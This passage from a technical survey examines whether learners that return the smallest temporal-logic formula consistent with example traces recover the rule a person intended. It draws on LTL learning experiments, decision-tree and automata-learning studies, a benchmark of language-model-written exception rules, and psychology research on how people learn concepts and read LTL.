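| F q implies (p U q) | 6 | p U q | 3 |

None of the 30 learned formulas, including these six, is equivalent to its target, so each of the three learners recovered none of the ten targets. All but one of the formulas have fewer nodes than their targets. In the second and last rows, the learner drops the condition "if q ever happens", as described above.

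Fahim and colleagues conclude that their learner's formulas tend to be logically closer to the targets, but they had no formal measure of closeness and leave one to future work. Judging closeness by eye is risky because equivalent formulas can look different. In the second row, the modified version of Flie returned (p implies q) U q, which is equivalent to the robust learner's (not p) U q even though it looks further from the target. Until q first holds, "p implies q" is true only if p is false.

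Accuracy would not settle the matter either, because it depends on the source of the traces. For the target G(not p), plain Flie returned G p, which is nearly the opposite rule, and the other two learners returned "not p". On random traces of five steps, G p disagrees with the target only when p is always true or always false, which happens 6% of the time, while "not p" disagrees 47% of the time. If half the traces are positive, G p has the higher error, at 52% compared with 24% for "not p".

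The last figure also suggests that corruption may not be the main cause of these failures. The learners were allowed to mislabel up to 25% of the traces in the air conditioner cases, and the limit in the other cases was between 14% and 25%. On a balanced sample of clean random traces of any length, "not p" misclassifies just under 25%, so a learner with a 25% tolerance could return it even with perfect sensors. Fahim and colleagues do not report results for the same targets on clean traces, which would have separated the effect of the tolerance from that of the corruption.

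### A robot with planted failures

Ghiorzi and colleagues also tried a different kind of test, in which they knew the cause of a failure but had no target formula. A robot had to take an item from a person and carry it to a kitchen before its battery ran out. Its log recorded whether it held the item, its battery level and its position, which they converted into twelve propositions. (The position propositions are the bits of the robot's coordinates written in binary.)

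In the first simulation, the smallest formula required the robot to eventually reach an area roughly matching its destination. It separated successes from failures but ignored the battery. Ghiorzi and colleagues then switched off the two position propositions in that formula by hand, and the learner returned a longer formula that came much closer to explaining the failures. It required the robot to enter the kitchen area and to have at least a quarter of its charge left just afterwards.

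In the second simulation, they blocked one passage at a time:

| Blocked passage | Smallest formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| To the person | F grasp | The robot holds the item at some point |
| To the kitchen | F G k | The robot ends in the kitchen area |
| To the charging station | F G k | The same |

Here k is one bit of the robot's position, and F G k depends only on the last step. The learner returned the same formula for two different causes of failure because in both cases the successful runs ended in the kitchen and the failed ones did not, so the formula described success without identifying what prevented it. When Ghiorzi and colleagues switched off k in the blocked charging station case, the learner returned a formula meaning that the robot does not end up near the station, where the failed runs got stuck.

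These formulas correctly describe the difference between the two groups of runs, and they may well predict new runs. But someone who did not know the cause would have little reason to switch off those particular propositions.

### Why random traces are easier than demonstrations

Random traces vary every proposition at every step, so patterns that are not part of the target soon break. If the target is (not h) U g and each trace has five random steps, the formula F g, "reach the goal at some point", disagrees with the target on 310 of the 1,024 possible traces, or 30%. It therefore fits ten random labelled traces less than 3% of the time. The formula "G(not h) and F g", which is stricter than the target, disagrees on 651 traces and fits all ten in less than one in 20,000 samples.

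Suppose a person demonstrates the task ten times, always reaching the goal and never entering the hazard. Both rival formulas fit all ten runs, and more runs of this kind would not help tell them apart. The environment also makes propositions correlate. In the robot's log, for example, being in the kitchen and having completed the task nearly always coincide, while a random generator would vary them separately.

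The number of steps in a recorded log also depends on how often the sensors take readings, so Ghiorzi and colleagues merged consecutive steps with identical propositions. This shortened the data by a factor of up to 86, but it also changed the meaning of the operator X from "at the next reading" to "after the next change".

Random traces are harder to learn from than demonstrations in one respect, because they may never contain a long sequence of actions that a person would perform on the first attempt. Sampling from the target's automaton fixes this, but it requires already having the target. On balance, the usual tests probably overstate how often a learner would recover a rule from a person's examples. The earlier results from positive traces alone and from the DISS demonstrations support this conclusion.

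### Decision trees of every size

Tests of LTL learners evaluate one consistent formula per sample, so they cannot show whether a slightly larger formula would have done better. Researchers have studied that question more directly with decision trees, which classify an object by checking one feature at a time.

Murphy and Pazzani (1994), in *Exploring the Decision Forest*, used a massively parallel computer to build every decision tree consistent with a set of training examples, then measured how accurately trees of each size classified new examples. On many of their problems, which were mostly artificial, the smallest consistent trees were less accurate on average than slightly larger ones.

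Further experiments showed that this depended on the target. A preference for small trees worked well when a small tree could express the target, but a preference for larger trees worked better when the target needed a large one. This is partly a matter of logic, because if the smallest correct tree has eight nodes, every tree with fewer is wrong somewhere. When there are few examples, one of these smaller trees will often fit them all, and a learner that minimizes size then has to choose a wrong tree. Likewise, such a learner will miss a 7-node temporal rule if a 4-node formula fits the sample.

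The experiment counts against the assumption that the smallest hypothesis that fits is generally the best predictor. It does not support choosing a larger hypothesis at random, because averages over trees of one size do not show how well the single smallest tree for a given sample predicts, and most trees of eight nodes are not the correct one.

In *Further Experimental Evidence against the Utility of Occam's Razor*, Webb (1996) added branches to trees produced by C4.5, a widely used learning program. The branches affected only regions that contained no training examples, so the trees still classified every training example as before. Webb assigned labels in those regions on the assumption that similar objects usually belong to the same class. On a range of common learning tasks, the larger trees were more accurate on average than the originals.

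Webb's trees did better because the added parts reflected a useful assumption about the data, not because the trees were larger. Adding branches that assign labels at random would probably make a tree worse. Similarly, a temporal learner could add a condition that the sample does not require but that experience with similar robots makes likely, such as staying out of hazards.

### Competitions in learning automata

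Public competitions have tested the recovery of deterministic finite automata on a larger scale. In Abbadingo One, held in 1997 and described by Lang, Pearlmutter and Price (1998), the organisers generated random automata with roughly 64 to 512 states. They gave competitors labelled binary strings and asked them to label new ones. To solve a problem, a competitor had to label at least 99% of the new strings correctly.

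One of the two winners, Rodney Price, used evidence-driven state merging. This method starts with a tree-shaped automaton that stores the training strings, then repeatedly merges two states that appear to behave alike. It favors the merge with the most support, measured by how many labels agree when the two states become one. Each merge makes the automaton smaller, but the method does not guarantee the smallest consistent automaton. Its use of support also distinguishes it from a pure size rule, which would treat all consistent automata of the same size alike.

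The 2010 StaMInA competition used automata that resembled models of software, with about 50 states and up to 50 symbols. The winning program, DFASAT by Marijn Heule and Sicco Verwer, first merged states by evidence and then used a satisfiability solver on what remained. When the data were sparse, it solved the problem several times with some randomness and classified each new string by a vote of the resulting automata.

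Voting is sensible when several small automata of the same or nearly the same size fit the data, because they may disagree about a new string, and keeping only the smallest hides that disagreement. But a vote produces only labels, so it gives up the main attraction of a small formula, which is a single readable rule. Both competitions also scored only prediction, so the results do not show that the winners recovered the targets exactly.

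### Exception rules written by language models

Language models can now write logical rules, and the rules they write vary widely in length. *ABD* (Batzoglou, 2026) used this variation to compare short and long rules on new cases. The benchmark has 600 problems in first-order logic, which can describe objects and relations between them. Each problem gives a default, such as "birds fly unless they are exceptional", and several worlds of 9 to 12 objects in which some objects break the default. The model must write one formula that picks out the exceptions in every world. The formula is valid if the default holds for all the other objects, and among valid formulas the best mark the fewest exceptions.

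Batzoglou tested eleven models, then checked their formulas on five new worlds per problem. The comparison by length used problems for which several models had found valid formulas. Formulas no longer than the reference, the rule used to generate the problem, stayed valid on the new worlds 85% of the time, compared with 28% for longer formulas. Many of the longer formulas listed special cases that fitted the original worlds, like the mechanical list of first differences in the first section.

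However, a rule that is too broad can easily pass the validity test. "Every bird is exceptional" is valid in every world because the default then applies to no birds. Batzoglou therefore also counted how many exceptions a formula marks beyond the minimum. Among formulas that stayed valid on the new worlds, this excess grew by 0.95 objects per world for the shorter formulas and by 0.52 for the longer ones. Very small formulas tended to underfit by marking too many exceptions.

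The table shows results for four of the models on the problems with fully described worlds. Each cell gives the share of formulas that stayed valid, then the growth in excess exceptions.

| Model | Under 15 nodes | 15 to 29 nodes | 30 nodes or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98%, +1.5 | 62%, +0.6 | 50%, 0.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97%, +1.7 | 65%, +0.9 | 17%, +0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100%, +1.9 | 77%, +0.4 | 15%, +0.6 |
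| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 96%, +1.6 | 57%, +0.7 | 75%, +0.1 |

The drop from the first column to the second occurs within each model, so weaker models' tendency to write longer formulas does not fully explain it. The third column is less regular, since DeepSeek-Reasoner's longest formulas survived more often than its medium ones, though it wrote few long formulas on average.

The 85% figure is also partly due to how Batzoglou built the problems. For each one, the generator collected simple rival formulas, including shortcuts that models had used before, and added worlds that made those rivals invalid or uneconomical. It discarded the problem if any rival survived. A short formula that fits the resulting worlds has therefore passed a test designed to eliminate simple rivals. Someone who gives a robot a few examples usually hasn't chosen them to do this, so a short temporal formula that fits them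 deserves less confidence. The scoring also differs, because an overly broad temporal formula fails once the examples include a negative trace that it accepts, whereas an overly broad rule in Batzoglou's problems loses only points for economy.

The instructions told the models to put validity first, then few exceptions, then a short formula, so these results do not show whether language models prefer simple rules without such instructions. GPT-5.4 came closest to the minimum number of exceptions, but its valid formulas averaged 66 nodes and only 25% of its answers were valid on the new worlds. Grok 4.1 Fast's valid formulas averaged 11 nodes, and 82% of its answers were valid on the new worlds. Both models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may behave differently.

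Sun and Saparov (2025) tested the preference for simple explanations in *Language Models Do Not Follow Occam's Razor*. They gave models an incomplete description of a world and some observations, then scored the models' hypotheses partly by how economically they explained the observations. The models handled simple worlds but had trouble producing good hypotheses for more complex ones, even when given worked examples.

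## Studies of the rules people form and write

Recovery experiments start from a formula the researchers chose. When the rule comes from a person, a learner that returns the smallest consistent formula recovers the rule only if it is shorter, in the learner's language, than every other formula that fits the examples. Psychologists have measured which rules people learn easily and which they infer from examples, mostly using rules about shapes and colours. Other researchers have tested how well people read and write LTL.

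### Boolean complexity

In *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, Feldman (2000) showed 215 people drawings of amoebas that differed in three or four two-valued features, such as the shape and size of their nuclei. For each invented species, a screen showed every possible amoeba, sorted into members and non-members. Participants studied the screen for 10 to 20 seconds and then classified the same amoebas one at a time. The experiment covered all 41 logically distinct types of rule that separate two, three or four amoebas from the rest.

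Feldman measured each rule by its Boolean complexity, the number of times features appear in the shortest equivalent formula built from "and", "or" and "not". "Round and large, or round and not large" has complexity 1 because it reduces to "round". Accuracy fell as complexity rose. People also did better when the species was the smaller of the two groups. Together these two factors explained about half of the variation in accuracy.

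The second factor may explain an old finding that people learn "a and b" more easily than "a or b". Both have complexity 2, but "a and b" is true for only one of the four combinations of truth values, while "a or b" is true for three. An LTL learner that counts nodes treats the two as equally simple.

Feldman's heuristics for finding the shortest formulas missed some of them. The table lists the six types of rule that pick out four of the eight objects described by features a, b and c. In 1961, Shepard and colleagues found that type I was easiest for people, followed by type II, then types III, IV and V, which were about equally hard, and finally type VI.

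| Type | Rule | Feldman's complexity | Shortest with and, or, not | Shortest if "iff" is also basic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | not a | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| II | a and b are both present or both absent | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| III | (c and not b) or (not a and not c) | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| IV | at least two of the three are absent | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| V | a is present exactly when b and c both are | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| VI | an even number of the three are present | 10 | 10 | 3 |

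Feldman's values match the human order of difficulty exactly. The corrected values match it less well, because types II and III tie but people find type II easier. If "iff" is a basic operator, the rule for type VI becomes shorter than those for types III and IV, although people find type VI the hardest. So how well a rule's length predicts its difficulty depends on which operators are basic, as one would expect from the grue example.

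The result also has limited implications for an LTL learner, because participants saw every object with its label, so only one rule fitted, up to equivalence. The experiment measured how hard a rule is to take in and remember, whereas an LTL learner has to choose among many rules that fit. Feldman later suggested, in *The Simplicity Principle in Human Concept Learning*, that people induce the simplest category consistent with the examples. Chater (2000), in *The logic of human learning*, called the original result important but confined to a restricted domain, and asked how far it would generalize.

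### Which operators predict people's guesses

Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2016), in *The Logical Primitives of Thought*, studied how people choose among competing rules. Online, 1,596 people each tried to learn one or more of 108 concepts by working out what an invented word, "wudsy", meant. Each screen showed up to five objects of varying shape, colour and size. Participants marked the ones they thought were wudsy, saw the correct answers, and moved on to the next of 25 screens, with the earlier answers still visible. Many rules fitted the first few screens, so the guesses show which rules people favoured.

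Piantadosi and his co-authors then built a model learner for each of several sets of logical operators, extending earlier work by Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2008). Each model generally gives rules that need more operators a lower prior probability, and updates these probabilities as labelled objects arrive. It also allows for noise and fading memory. The researchers fitted each model to people's answers on one series of screens and scored it on a different series. The table shows how far each model's log-likelihood fell below the best model's for the concepts that need only Boolean operators.

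| Operators | Shortfall | Variation in answers explained |
|---|---|---|
| and, or, not, implies, iff | 0 | 88% |
| and, or, not, iff | 8 | 88% |
| and, or, not | 130 | 87% |
| and, or, not, implies | 144 | 87% |
| "not both" (NAND) only | 519 | 84% |
| all five, but with no preference for short rules | 2,825 | 77% |

Two sets that restrict how "and", "or" and "not" combine came between the sets in the second and third rows. A statistical test found no reliable difference between the richest set and these two or those in the second and third rows.

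These results support a preference for short rules, since removing it worsened predictions far more than any change of operators did. They also count against a minimal syntax, because NAND can express every Boolean rule, but lengths measured in NAND predict people's guesses less well. An LTL learner that aims to match people should therefore have several familiar operators, even redundant ones. The choice among reasonable sets of operators made little difference to average predictions, though it can still determine which formula the learner picks for a particular small sample.

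Piantadosi and his co-authors estimated a separate probability for each operator in the models, and found that "iff" and "implies" improved the predictions even though they had low probabilities. That suggests including such operators but giving them a larger weight than "and" when measuring a formula's size, which some LTL learners allow. If "iff" had a large enough weight, the type VI rule above would no longer count as simple.

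Other concepts in the experiment, such as "there is another object of the same shape", needed quantifiers. The best model for all 108 concepts had "for all", "there exists" and a separate operator for "at most one". F and G are quantifiers over time steps, so this gives some support for making both basic instead of defining them through U. It also suggests adding an operator for "at most once", which standard LTL lacks. But that model explained only 66% of the variation, and the objects were shown on a screen with no order in time.

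The participants sometimes seem to have missed the intended rule in the same way a learner does. When "wudsy" meant "blue, and another object has the same shape", Piantadosi and colleagues think people may have learned just "blue", which was usually right. Asking participants to state the rule in words did not settle what they had learned, because people learning "the single tallest object" and "one of the tallest" both wrote "tallest".

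### Memory for sequences

Rules over time involve order and repetition. In *A theory of memory for binary sequences*, Planton, van Kerkoerle and colleagues (2021) played people a repeating sequence of two tones, A and B, and asked them to respond when a repetition contained a wrong tone. They predicted that the longer a sequence's shortest description in a proposed mental language, the harder the sequence would be to remember. The language has two basic instructions, "same tone" and "other tone", and can repeat any block of instructions a given number of times, including blocks that contain other blocks. A description's length depends on how many instructions it has and how many digits are in its repeat counts.

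For ten sequences of 16 tones, description length correlated at 0.98 with a combined score for speed and errors, and at 0.94 with people's ratings of complexity. For twelve sequences of 12 tones, the correlations were 0.63 and 0.61. The effect was weaker for 8 tones and disappeared for 6 when the researchers excluded the sequence AAAAAA. They suggest that people can remember six tones without compressing them. People also detected a wrong tone more easily when it broke a common transition, such as A usually being followed by B. For short sequences, these transitions mattered more than description length.

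Even in this language, people do not always seem to use the shortest description. The shortest one for ABBAAB treats it as AB, BA, AB, which splits the two runs of identical tones. Planton and colleagues recalculated the lengths using only descriptions that keep such runs whole, which raised the measured complexity of 58% of the sequences. In pooled data from 113 participants, the new measure predicted performance better than the original one and other published measures of complexity. Al Roumi, Planton and colleagues later extended the work to brain activity in *Brain-imaging evidence for compression of binary sound sequences in human memory* (2023).

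The mental language differs from LTL in two ways that matter for a learner. First, it can express counts concisely. A 16-tone sequence can alternate in runs of one, two, four or eight tones, and all four versions have the same description length in the mental language. People also performed about equally well on them. LTL has no repeat count and must express the number with X operators, so "A at the first step" takes one node and "A at the eighth step" takes eight. If a person means "take eight readings, then rest for eight steps", the rule may be simple to them but long in LTL. The smallest formula consistent with a few examples would then probably be a different rule. Regular expressions, which PSL adds to LTL, are closer to the mental language in this respect.

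Second, an expression in the mental language describes one sequence exactly, whereas an LTL formula usually accepts many traces. The language has no equivalent of F, which leaves open when an event happens. The experiments therefore show how people remember a single trace, but not how simple they find a rule about many traces, such as "reach the goal at some point."

### Reading and writing LTL

One reason to return a small formula is that a person can read and check it. Raha and colleagues wrote in 2022 that LTL formulas are typically easy for people to interpret, but tests of readers suggest that they are harder to interpret than this.

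In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman and colleagues first had 90 students write and answer questions about LTL to find where people go wrong. They then gave the most revealing questions to three more groups. On some questions, people translated a short formula into English, and on others they wrote a formula for an English sentence. In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues repeated the exercise with five more groups. The first three rows below come from the earlier study and the rest from the later one. The questions varied, so small differences between groups mean little.

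| Group | People | Wrong when reading | Wrong when writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students in a logic course | 57 | 23% | 47% |
| Researchers who had used LTL | 29 | 15% | 28% |
| Logic students, thinking aloud | 11 | 24% | 47% |
| Students on an agents course, 2023 | 22 | 16% | 21% |
| Students on the same course, 2024 | 18 | 16% | 25% |
| Attendees of a symposium on finite-trace logic, and colleagues | 24 | 20% | 34% |
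| Beginners, before a lecture on LTL | 31 | 48% | 66% |
| Beginners, after the lecture | 24 | 39% | 63% |

The formulas were short and described simple things such as three coloured lights. Participants generally had no software to check what their formulas meant, so error rates may be lower in practice. But real specifications are also longer, which could raise error rates.

Many people mistakenly read "a U b" as if b did not have to happen. About half of the 57 logic students did so when translating formulas into English. This mistake affects the hazard rule, because such a reader would take (not h) U g for the rule's weak version. Others believed that a has to stop when b begins.

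The most common writing error in the earlier study was to leave out a G. People wrote G(x implies y) when the sentence required G(x implies G y), or left out the G at the front. Another frequent error in the later study concerned "red is on exactly once". On infinite traces a correct formula is

(not red) U (red and X G(not red))

but 14 people, including researchers, wrote F(red and X G(not red)). This says that red is on at some step and never again, and it allows any number of earlier red steps. It has seven nodes where the correct formula has nine.

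Researchers who write a target formula by hand can make the same mistakes, and the target then misstates the task.

### Approving the wrong formula

Learners that minimize size often drop the same operators as people do. For example, Fahim and colleagues' learner returned "not p" for G(not p). People may not notice the missing G, though a careful reader would. Greenman and colleagues found that when people misplaced a G or F while reading a formula, they more often added one than overlooked one. For instance, "red implies X X X red" applies only if red is on at the first step, but four of the researchers and four of the students who thought aloud misread it, typically as a rule about every step.

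Suppose a person means "never enter the hazard" and the learner returns "not h". The person may read the formula as "never h" and approve it, but the robot's planner will apply it as written, which rules out the hazard only at the first step. The person's approval is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, because it shows only that the formula, as they read it, matches the task.

Prasad, Austen and colleagues argue that approval will also be unreliable because laziness, trust in automation and a wish to get the job done will lead people to confirm formulas without really judging them. Like LtlTalk, their tool PICK instead asks people to classify traces on which two candidate formulas disagree. In their experiments, this worked significantly better than showing people the candidates, and it helped catch cases in which no candidate was right.

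*Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) describes a user study whose participants had essentially no knowledge of LTL. They classified a median of 8 traces when there were three candidate formulas, 10 when there were seven, and 13 when there were nine. That is a manageable number, but the candidates were formulas that people had written in the earlier surveys. A learner that searches for the smallest consistent formula might not have produced the right one.

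None of these studies tests whether a learner that picks the smallest fitting formula recovers the task a person intended. In the psychology experiments, researchers chose the rules or sequences and asked participants to learn them. A person teaching a robot starts with a rule and then chooses examples, and the rule may come from a safety requirement, which need not be easy to learn. The person may also not have decided how the rule applies in every case. According to Prasad and colleagues, classifying traces can show people where their idea of the rule is unclear.

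In a direct test, people would label runs according to a task of their own, and the learner would produce a formula from those labels. The same people would then label new runs on which that formula and its close alternatives disagree. They would have to do this without seeing the formula, because otherwise they might interpret it as their own rule.
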